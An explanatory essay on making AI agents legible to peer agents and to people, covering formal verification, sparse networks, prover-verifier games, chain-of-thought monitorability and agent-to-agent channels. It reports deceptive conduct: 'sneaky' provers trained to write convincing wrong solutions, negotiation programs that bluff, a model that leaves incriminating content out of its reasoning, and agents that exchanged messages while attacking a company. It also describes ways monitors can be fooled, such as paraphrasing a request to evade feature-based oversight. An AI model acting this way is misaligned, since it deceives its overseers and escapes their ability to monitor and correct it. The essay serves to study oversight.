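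Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model, so they check one layer at a time. Bounds carried through successive layers often become too loose to be useful.

A person can read the two-neuron proof and see why the claim holds. For a network with 300 neurons, a proof might list thousands of cases, such as one where neuron 17 is on and neuron 204 is off, with a calculation for each. Like the 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers, it would show A's staff that the claim holds, but not how their agent decides. If B's agent relied on a verifier like this, making A's agent legible to its peers would not help people understand it.

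### Training networks to be easier to verify

A could also make the verifier's job easier while training its agent. In 2018 Kai Xiao and colleagues at MIT identified two properties that help. The first is weight sparsity, meaning that most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. Sparsity alone made some previously intractable problems solvable. The second is stability, meaning that a neuron stays on, or stays off, for every input in question, so the verifier never has to split on it. Training for stability made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

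Having few connections probably helps people understand a network more than having stable neurons does, because a network with few connections is easier to trace by hand. A stable neuron is easier for the verifier to handle, but a person who looks at it still doesn't know what it represents.

A network can lose much of its accuracy when the guarantee has to be strong. One standard test uses small photographs in ten categories and lets an attacker change the brightness of each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. By 2024, the best networks trained for this test could guarantee the right answer on only about 35% of the photographs. They classified roughly half of the unaltered photographs correctly, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. Firm A would hesitate to accept that loss of accuracy for one deal.

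Ladner and Althoff applied verification to the explanation instead of the model. Interpretability researchers often study a language model using a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, which represents the model's activity as a short list of features with labels that people can read. If a small change in the prompt's wording alters the list but not what the model does, the list is a poor guide to the model.

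In tests across five families of models, the list of the 20 strongest features changed a great deal when a sentence was reworded. After one word was replaced with a synonym, roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 stayed the same in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When an AI rewrote the whole sentence, this fell to between 2 and 11. In one example, paraphrasing a request about cultivating a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture, so an overseer who relied on them would have let the request through.

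They then retrained one stand-in, for layer 6 of OpenAI's GPT-2, to keep its worst-case mismatch with the model small. The verified limit on the mismatch fell by about 90%. The stand-in also became simpler, with about 14 features active at a time, 81% fewer than before. This is the clearest case in this literature of training a network to be easier to verify and also making it easier to read.

However, the verifier could guarantee that a feature would survive a paraphrase for only two or three of the 20 strongest. This may be partly because the model itself is erratic, since it changed its predicted next word after 21% of the single-synonym swaps. Even a faithful stand-in can lack a feature for something dangerous, and an overseer would then never see it. The researchers retrained the stand-in, not GPT-2, so the result doesn't show that a model becomes more readable when it becomes more provable.

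### Networks built to be read

Some researchers start by designing the network so that people can follow it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero. For a given task, the researchers remove the parts of the model it doesn't need and examine the circuit that remains. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

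In one task, the sparse model must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A programmer can follow this without special training.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The remaining weights are zero and need no explanation, so most of the network is easy to account for. This may slightly overstate how understandable the network is, because knowing what each weight does is not the same as knowing what thousands of them do together.

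The main drawback of sparse models is the computation they need, which OpenAI's researchers estimated at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of similar ability. This makes the approach impractical for the most capable systems. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between capability and readability. The researchers also want to train sparse models to imitate the internal workings of existing models, and then read the sparse copies instead. But as with any stand-in, somebody would have to show that the copy matches the original.

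Weight sparsity is the strongest candidate for a redesign that helps both verifiers and people. It doesn't give B a proof on its own, because the researchers confirm a circuit by checking that it still performs the task on test examples, and an unusual request could send the model down another path. A guarantee would require combining the readable circuit with bounds on everything else, which would probably run into the same structureless errors that Gross and colleagues met.

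### Whether a readable model is usually available

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people often don't need to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Many different models may be about equally accurate on a given set of data, and if that group is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple model. Researchers call the group a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

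Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product with a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She showed that a short rule was about as accurate. The rule predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences.

On this view, A should be able to find a readable agent that performs as well as its current one, and wanting proofs might lead it to look for one. There are reasons to doubt that this extends to general systems. Reoffending depends on much that court records don't contain, so a complicated model can find little that a simple one misses. In 2023 Rudin and colleagues themselves linked large Rashomon sets to noise of this kind. Programming is different, because a program either works or it doesn't, and a model that knows more will write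 better programs. A model that answers questions about medicine, law and geography also has to store far more facts than a short list of rules can hold.

Even if an equally good readable model exists, somebody has to find it and supply the compute to run it. Leskelä expects Rudin's idea to carry over poorly to general intelligence when systems compete and computational efficiency matters. The large amount of compute that weight-sparse models need supports this view, though better training methods could reduce it.

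The best argument on the other side is Leskelä's suggestion that later AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read. General intelligence might rest on compact building blocks that today's messy training happens not to find, and highly capable systems might look for them to make more credible deals. But Leskelä says human researchers may be unable to find these designs. People might be able to learn such a design once they saw it, as students learn theorems they could never have proved. Or the design might be compact but still take far more working memory to understand than a person has.

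Many deals require abilities much narrower than general intelligence. A decision about lending pallets depends on a few meaningful numbers and a noisy forecast, which is close to the cases where Rudin's argument is strongest. A could probably use a one-page rule for it and lose very little.

### Leaving the network alone

A could also avoid redesigning its agent by putting a short program between the network and the warehouse doors, just as a short negotiator could represent the network in an arena. Whenever B's request meets the agreed terms and the pallets are in stock, the program releases them, whatever the network recommends.

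B's agent could then prove what it needs from the short program alone. A's staff could read the program too, but this wouldn't help them understand the network. This approach is likely to be much cheaper than the methods above, so a demand for proofs may not put much pressure on firms to make their networks understandable.

The weakness is that the network can still bypass the program. It could move the pallets to another depot on Sunday night, so that the stock is never there when B asks. Leskelä similarly worries that an AI agent made of separate modules could use a trustworthy one in an underhanded way. Before its redesign, an agent could also set up something that no inspection of the new version would reveal, such as a script on another computer that cancels deliveries.

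B could respond by asking for a minimum stock level, which a second short program could enforce. B could then ask for limits on transfers between depots, cancelled deliveries and anything else that affects the deal. As these demands cover more of what the network does, short programs eventually can't enforce them without taking over the network's job. Only then would B need proofs about the network itself, and a verifier could still provide some of them without explaining how the network works.

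## Whether reasoning written for a machine checker is readable by people

Firm B might accept something weaker than a proof about A's network. Whenever A's agent makes a claim, such as that it can lend 80 pallets on Friday, it could write out its reasoning in ordinary words and numbers for a program at B to check. A's staff could read the same text, but whether they would understand it depends on how training a model to satisfy a machine checker changes its writing.

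The most direct experiment on this was in 2024, when Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong language model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, then tested whether people also found them easier to check.

### A game between a strong model and a weak one

The method is called a prover-verifier game, and Cem Anil and colleagues introduced it in 2021. The prover is the strong model, which writes solutions, and the verifier is the weak model, which scores them. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the verifier had used only about a thousandth of the prover's computation in its initial training. The task was grade-school maths, with problems whose answers the researchers already knew. They first gave both models a little extra training on maths written by people, and then repeated three steps:

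1. They collected solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and trained the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They trained the prover to raise its score from this verifier. The prompt told it to play one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for convincing solutions that were right, and in the sneaky role for convincing solutions that were wrong.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material and began another round with fresh copies of both models.

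In the sneaky role, the prover produces mistakes that the verifier trains on. A trick that works in one round becomes part of the verifier's training for the next, so the prover has to find a different one.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average score for other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions:

| Solution | Right answer? | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
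|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| 2 | No | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | Yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | No | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Solution 3 is right, but in the helpful role it gets no more reward than the two wrong ones because the verifier gave it a low score. The prover therefore learns to avoid correct solutions that the verifier can't follow. The researchers also tried a reward that depended first on whether a solution fit the role and second on the verifier's score, but with that reward the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool.

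The sneaky solutions changed a good deal over the rounds. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade a boy had left to sell, rambled about his relatives and fate. A later one was about two flatmates painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. Its only error was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three and each paid $100 instead of $75.

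The verifier improved too. The researchers attacked it with new sneaky provers trained only to beat it. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of these attacks succeeded after the first round. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, it stayed vulnerable until round 4.

### What people made of the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The contractors had to judge the working as well as the final answer. After excluding four people who did no better than guessing, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

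For comparison, the researchers also trained a copy of the prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and largely unintelligible, often solving the same problem several ways, although the answers were still right. The contractors took longer to judge these solutions and, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less heavily optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

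The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, the contractors judged them as well as they judged the solutions the model wrote before the game, and the model solved many more problems. The researchers were surprised that training against a small model helped people. But the model had started out imitating maths written by people, so the game seems to have preserved readable writing more than it created it.

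The wrong solutions in the main study were all honest mistakes, but a firm deciding whether to trust a rival worries about deliberate ones. Only an earlier pilot tested people on sneaky solutions, which are wrong on purpose. Ten people had a minute for each problem, and they caught most of the flaws at first but fewer in later rounds. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because the judges saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired.

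If the pilot is right, the game made honest solutions easier for people to judge and dishonest ones harder. The verifier could keep up because it trained on each round's sneaky solutions. The contractors had no such training, and A's staff would be in the same position if they relied on their own reading of a rival's arguments.

### What legibility costs, and a way to avoid paying

Training a model to be easy to check can reduce its performance, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that a model trained with a prover-verifier game kept about half of the improvement that came from training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the game-trained model and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. These figures imply that accuracy was roughly 40% before either kind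 of training.

A 20-point loss would be hard for A to accept in an agent that forecasts demand. Kirchner and colleagues thought their figure might be too pessimistic, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, only to get answers right, and then stopped training it. A separate translator received each problem with the solver's solution and rewrote the solution for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's final answer and, when that answer was right, for convincing the verifier. A "sneaky" translator received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

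The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on 1,024 test problems, so almost nothing was lost:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Separating solving from explaining may not account for the whole gap between the last two rows. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its proof, and that letting it do so might have reduced the tax.

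They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They noticed that the text became shorter and better organised, and they call for human studies. The claim that the tax has gone therefore applies only to accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that a translator makes solutions easier for people to check, as Kirchner's helpful prover did.

Even if the translations were easy to read, people would learn less about the solver from them than they might think. "Faithful" here means only that the two final answers match, so the translator can reach that answer by another route. Suppose A's solver refuses to lend B stock because it has learned to refuse requests that arrive on Mondays. The translator could write a sound argument that A needs the stock for its own customers. B's checker could accept every step, and A's staff would misunderstand how their agent works. The Lean translation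 that quietly repaired a faulty proof has the same drawback.

### When the checker is another firm's agent

Two capable AI systems would mostly lack the conditions that made OpenAI's experiment work. In that experiment, the verifier was far weaker than the prover, it learned from problems with known answers, and both models started from human writing. B's agent might be as capable as A's. The claims it checks may have no known answers, or the answers may come only later, when the pallets arrive or fail to arrive. And if the two agents trained against each other for long enough, the influence of the human writing they started from could fade.

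Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, which gives some evidence about the difference in ability:

| Verifier's compute compared with the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable, and the prover wrote poor, repetitive solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Training worked much as described above |
| Equal | The prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust |

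The last row comes closest to an exchange between peers, and readability suffered there. One possible reason is that a prover similar to its verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. The evidence is thin, because the researchers didn't tune the training separately for each size and the human judgments for the equal-sized pair came from the flawed pilot. Still, it suggests that checks by a weaker machine helped people partly because the machine was weaker, since a verifier that can fill in missing steps gives the prover little reason to include them.

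In another variant, also from the pilot, the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for pleasing the verifier. The verifier generally became harder to exploit over successive rounds, but people's accuracy did not change significantly.

A verifier can also learn to judge solutions by their style instead of their correctness. Early in OpenAI's game, the helpful and sneaky solutions differed so much in style that a very small model could tell them apart almost perfectly, so a verifier trained on them could score well without checking any maths. The difference faded in later rounds, when the small model did little better than chance. Two agents that trained together might settle on a similar marker of good faith, which would give their overseers no information and would stop working once somebody copied it.

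*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most research has used these games in training. B's agent, however, needs to check particular claims while the deal is running. The paper mentions one design that does this, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed verifier written by people questions the model about each answer. A's staff would at least know which questions the verifier asks, but they might struggle to do the verifier's checks themselves, since the paper also notes that a person may misjudge a check even when someone has spelled out how to do it.

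### Reasoning that no checker reads

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning makes sense to anyone. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how this training affects language drift, their term for the odd, nonstandard and seemingly meaningless wording that now appears in some models' reasoning. They prove that training on checkable answers places no limit on the drift, whereas training a model to imitate examples does. In their experiments, the drift appeared when a model had to learn a kind of reasoning that it hadn't learned in its original training.

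This fits the OpenAI result that people had most trouble with solutions to problems the model found hard. Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can expect, and they suggest that developers of the most advanced models can't make reasoning easier to monitor without losing performance. The proof shows that there is a loss but doesn't by itself show that it is large. Kim and Lee's translator avoids this loss by leaving the solver's reasoning unchanged, so the original reasoning stays as hard to read as before.

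A limit on drift may matter little if the text is still readable in practice, as one 2025 measurement suggested it was. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade five models' reasoning on difficult tests. The models' legibility scores ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their scores for including all the necessary steps ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%. No piece of reasoning scored below 50% for legibility. The problems the grader flagged were mostly repetitive or convoluted passages, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched into Chinese.

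The researchers tested whether the grader noticed bad text by scrambling reasoning, encoding it or rewriting it in an invented language. The legibility scores it gave fell to between 0 and 50%. But they graded reasoning only from problems that the models had solved, to avoid confusing poor reasoning with poor writing. This leaves out failed attempts, where the text may be worst. They also warn that their scores could overstate how easy a model is to monitor outside benchmarks.

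### Human readers and machine readers

People have found model reasoning harder to read than the AI grader did. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning about which events in a passage happened at the same time. Each person saw one of four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, an AI-written summary of it, an AI-written explanation, or a correct argument generated by a simple program. The raw reasoning averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for qualities such as being easy to follow, while the other kinds scored between 4.2 and 4.9. Readers rated the mental demand of the raw reasoning at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.31 for the program's arguments.

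Before collecting these ratings, the researchers used each kind of text to train four smaller models. The raw reasoning that people disliked produced the best results in three of the four, while the program's arguments, which people liked most, were among the least useful. Training a model is different from checking a claim, but the result does show that the text most helpful to a machine can differ from the text most helpful to a person.

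Some of the difficulty comes from how the text is presented. In Felder's *ReTrace* (2025), a controlled study, people understood a model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort when it was shown as an interactive diagram than when it was shown as raw text.

People struggle to tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones, and a better layout might not help. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using a model's reasoning on easy grade-school problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the deleted one as an influence on it. They then showed 80 people a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with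 25% for guessing. Education and experience with AI made no difference. Even on questions where at least half the participants agreed, the popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

One question concerned a runner who does 60-metre sprints. The model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on its earlier remark that it would break the problem down step by step, not on the sentence that gave the sprint's length. Without the remark, the model used its next sentence to begin planning what to work out first. This sort of influence is partly about the order in which the model says things, so people may have understood why the final answer was right, even though the test shows that they couldn't see from the text how one sentence led to the next. A reader could therefore follow every line of an agent's reasoning and still predict badly what it would do if the facts changed.

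Models don't necessarily read the text the way people do either. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from their 12 models and gave portions of them to two small models, with about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help the small models less. The correlation was moderate (−0.39) and barely changed when the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning.

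Longer reasoning generally helped the small models more. Google's Gemma 3 12B used 686 tokens on average, while NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716 and ranked second for helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third, even though people in Bhambri's study found its kind of reasoning the most tiring. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. A small model can process thousands of repetitive words, which may contain a step it needs, but a manager would prefer a summary.

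So text that suits a weak machine won't always suit people, though OpenAI's experiment might suggest that it would. OpenAI's verifier had to spot mistakes in a finished solution, as the people did, whereas Roytburg's small models had to continue an unfinished one. In a further test, small models did have to judge whether reasoning was correct. For maths, they flagged errors most reliably in the work of the models whose reasoning had been most helpful. For graduate-level science, this link disappeared once the researchers allowed for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to check the claims. People outside a field would have the same trouble, however well a model writes.

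Roytburg and colleagues also looked at three reward models, the AI systems developers use to score answers during training, and found that the models' scores had almost no connection with how helpful the reasoning was. This supports the view that readable reasoning is mostly a by-product of training on human text, and that developers may lose it if they don't select for it. The researchers didn't test human readers. They think adding legibility to the training reward might reduce its conflict with accuracy.

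### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Astra's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

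Text can be readable without being monitorable, because it can leave out what a monitor is looking for. OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

The results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. It still takes the trend seriously and concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely on the chain of thought. This is a notable change from its 2024 experiment, which tried to make the written reasoning itself easier to check.

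Some researchers have worried more about Astra's design than about its test results. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. They weren't necessarily saying that it had made Astra harder to monitor.

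Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, argued to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that even if OpenAI goes no further, others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The legibility tax suggests that a shared standard would be needed. If readable reasoning reduces accuracy or speed, a company that insists on it alone falls behind rivals that don't, and its customers may never see the reasoning they would be giving up accuracy or speed for.

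## The formats AI systems use to communicate with each other

Even if company A's agent reasons in readable text, company B's agent receives only what A's agent sends. Companies' agents mostly send each other ordinary words or labelled data, so A's staff can usually read the messages. But the messages reveal very little about how either agent works, and researchers have built faster channels that carry no words.

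### What agents send each other today

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a leading standard for messages between different companies' agents. Google released it in April 2025 and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. By April 2026, more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol connects an AI application to tools and data, whereas A2A connects independent agents.

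If the two warehouses used A2A, a loan would go roughly like this:

1. A publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that gives the agent's name, a description, a list of skills and instructions for connecting.
2. B's agent reads the card and sends a message asking for 80 pallets.
3. A's agent either replies directly or opens a task, which has a status such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected".
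4. A's agent returns the result, perhaps a delivery note.

The messages and results are made up of parts, and each part holds exactly one of four kinds of content:

| Content | Warehouse example | Whether a manager could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "We can lend 80 pallets on Friday" | Yes |
| Structured data | Quantity: 80, day: Friday | Usually, if the labels are plain |
| Link | The address of a stock report | Only if the file is readable and still there |
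| Raw bytes | A scanned contract, or numbers from inside a model | With the right software, if at all |

A doesn't have to reveal how its agent decides. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Version 0.2.1, on Google's project site, already had the goal of letting agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools, so the principle predates version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* attributes it to companies wanting to protect private data and intellectual property. A had the same reasons for refusing to hand over its program.

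So A2A makes agents easy to find and hire, but it doesn't make them legible to their peers in the way a deal requires. The card is A's own description of its agent, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma it is only a promise, even if A signs it. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), compares the examples a card gives of an agent's skills to "product copy".

Under the A2A protocol, agent A could put a machine-checkable proof in a raw-bytes part, and agent B could demand one. According to Google's *A2A Extensions*, anybody can define and publish an extension to the protocol, and an agent can refuse clients that don't follow an extension it marks as required. Overseers could use extensions too, and Google mentions one for tracing what agents did.

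People can mostly read the messages agents exchange, if someone keeps them. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A exchanges as "structured, observable", and says that agents delegate tasks without a human arranging the handoff. Under the specification, the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and it might not store messages from before the task began. A manager investigating why a warehouse is empty might therefore find a completed task but no record of the question that led to it. The staff who run the delegating agent would do better to keep their own full log than to rely on the other agent's records.

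### How agents drift away from English

Messages in words stay readable only if something keeps the words close to their ordinary meanings. Training that rewards only results may not do this, as with a model's written reasoning. The best-known example among agents is also the most misreported.

In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI lab, published an experiment in which two programs bargained over books, hats and balls. Each program had its own secret values for the items. The researchers trained the programs to imitate almost 6,000 negotiations between people, then had them bargain with each other and rewarded them for the value of the items they got. When both programs learned at once, their English deteriorated, and in one published exchange a program kept repeating "to me".

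The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to let only one program learn while the other kept its human-like English. But newspapers reported that summer that the programs had invented a secret language and that alarmed engineers had shut them down. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment isn't the same as shutting down an AI.

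A less famous result of the experiment, but a more worrying one for overseers, is that some programs learned to bluff in readable English. They feigned interest in an item worthless to them so that they could give it up later as a concession. To spot the bluff, a person reading the conversation would have needed to know how much each item was worth to the program.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews related work and concludes that a code can be useful to agents without being interpretable to people. Satwik Kottur and colleagues showed this in 2017 with a guessing game about objects of various shapes, colours and styles. When the agents had many symbols to choose from, they gave each object its own, like a stock number, so the symbol for a blue square was unrelated to the symbol for a blue circle. The code worked on familiar objects but did badly on new ones.

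Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela started with agents that had already learned human languages, which is closer to the situation today than starting with agents that have no language. One agent translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the researchers rewarded them only for the German. The German improved, but the English got worse. The English stayed closer to normal when the researchers also rewarded the agents for fluent English that matched a picture of the scene.

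*Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) suggests the simpler remedies of adjusting only a small part of the model, freezing some of its layers, or penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, if messages carry a penalty, training rewards agents for sending only the distinctions that their partners need. The same pressure would apply to the warehouses' agents. After a year of joint training on pallet loans, they might use a single odd word to mean "80 pallets, Friday, usual terms". The reason for the loan would probably be the first detail they omit, because B's agent can act without it, though a manager at A would want to know it.

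Drift doesn't automatically produce a private language, however. Sullivan and Koller found that models of the same type, trained on the same task but from different random seeds, became less legible to each other. If two firms trained their agents separately, each agent might end up with wording that the other agent and both firms' staff would find hard to follow. Unless they train the agents together, both firms therefore have an interest in plain English.

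Including people in the exchange seems to help. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) compared artificial languages developed among language models with ones developed between models and people. The models' own languages had more words with several meanings, which a listener had to work out from context. The mixed languages were closer to those that people develop, although the players found communication harder. Nine of the 15 participants thought their partner was a person. This was a small study of invented vocabularies, but it suggests that A could slow its agent's drift by having it regularly deal with human customers as well as B's agent.

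### What METR could read of 70,000 messages

Messages between AI systems can be hard for people to understand even when they are in English. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them while attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what three investigators could learn from these messages and files in six days.

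The agents had to write each message as the name of a folder, with underscores for spaces. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it was assigned to exploit a particular software bug. METR learned from the agent's reasoning that it was asking for ideas because no other part of the program used the bug's output, so there was nothing to exploit. METR thought other agents would find such messages hard to understand too, but they often seemed to understand them immediately. METR tentatively attributes this to the large amount of unstated context the agents shared, because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

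The volume was as much of an obstacle as the wording:

| Material | What METR could do with it |
|---|---|
| 5,855 files, split into more than a million fragments | It decoded 4,489, about three quarters, and ran or inspected far fewer |
| About 63,000 other messages | It sorted most of them by type automatically, and people read a selection |

Reading all 63,000 messages at ten seconds each would have taken 175 hours, and three people working ten hours a day for six days have only 180. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was itself often hard to understand. The investigators tried to check this work by hand but found the messages "difficult to interpret without extensive surrounding context". One agent left out a large amount of data while making a figure, and nobody noticed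 for some time.

METR had help that most overseers would lack. OpenAI gave it the full records of about 1,300 runs, including the agents' chains of thought, and METR relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. An outsider who had only the messages would probably have understood much less, even though they were written in words.

### How agents can pass numbers instead

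In latent communication, AI systems pass each other internal numerical states instead of words. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of 18 methods, sorts them mainly by what the sender passes on. The sender may pass embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model, or hidden states, the numbers that each layer sends to the next. Many newer systems pass the KV cache, a memory that a transformer builds up as it reads and uses as it writes.

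"KV" stands for key and value, which the model stores at every layer for each token it has processed. A key works like the label on a box, and a value like the contents. To produce the next token, the model forms a query, compares it with all the keys, and blends the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best.

*Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how one agent can use another's cache. Suppose that A's and B's agents run on the same model:

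1. A's agent reads its stock records and works on B's request, which fills its cache.
2. A's system sends the cache to B's system.
3. B's system places A's cache after the cache of its own agent's instructions, and renumbers the positions so that the two form one continuous sequence.
4. B's agent writes as usual. Its queries now find matches in both caches, as if it had read A's material itself.

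This works because a transformer's next word depends on the stored keys and values. It doesn't go back to the original words.

A simplified example shows why the models have to match. Suppose A's model stores the quantity, 80 pallets, under the key (4, 0) and the day, Friday, under the key (0, 4). B's copy of the model looks for quantities with the query (1, 0). Multiplying the query by each key, number by number, and adding the products gives the quantity a score of 4 and the day a score of 0. The softmax formula turns these scores into weights of 98% and 2%, so B's agent gets the quantity.

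If B uses a different model, which has learned to look for quantities with the query (0, 1), the same calculation gives 98% of the weight to Friday, and B's agent gets no warning that it has retrieved the wrong value. A translator could fix this by swapping the two numbers in every key and converting the values in a similar way. Real models use thousands of numbers instead of two, and may also differ in how many layers they have and how they split text into tokens.

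Researchers are working on translators that let different models share caches. Copies of one model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a learned alignment, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) reports that different models tend to have broadly comparable features, but that these don't line up neatly layer by layer. A translator therefore has to be trained for particular models, so two firms that had never dealt with each other wouldn't have one ready.

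### How much faster and more accurate it is

Text slows agents down because the sender has to produce it one token at a time and the receiver has to process it. The receiver also loses whatever the sender had worked out but not written. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that passing caches between copies of a model, without extra training, has consistently been more accurate than passing text in tests of mathematics, common sense and programming.

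Reported gains vary a lot. For LatentMAS, a 2025 system for copies of one model, they are up to about 15% in accuracy and a roughly fourfold increase in speed. For Cache-to-Cache, which translates between different models, they are 3% to 5% in accuracy and a doubling of speed over text. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) points out that Cache-to-Cache translates token by token, so both models must have read the same text. That makes it unsuitable for two agents that each know something the other doesn't, as the warehouses usually do. The paper's own translator sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments with differing texts, it was 8.5 times faster than communicating in words, and exact matches with the correct answer rose by 23%. It takes up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for Cache-to-Cache.

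Two studies cited in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) give reason to be cautious about the accuracy gains. In a controlled study by Wenzel, the latent channel matched text but never beat it. An audit by Zhang and Emu found that agents can appear to communicate while the channel carries little information, so a better score doesn't prove that the receiver used the message. *Draft-KV* (2026) examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache arrives. If the receiver does just as well with the cache from someone else's request, the message isn't what helped it.

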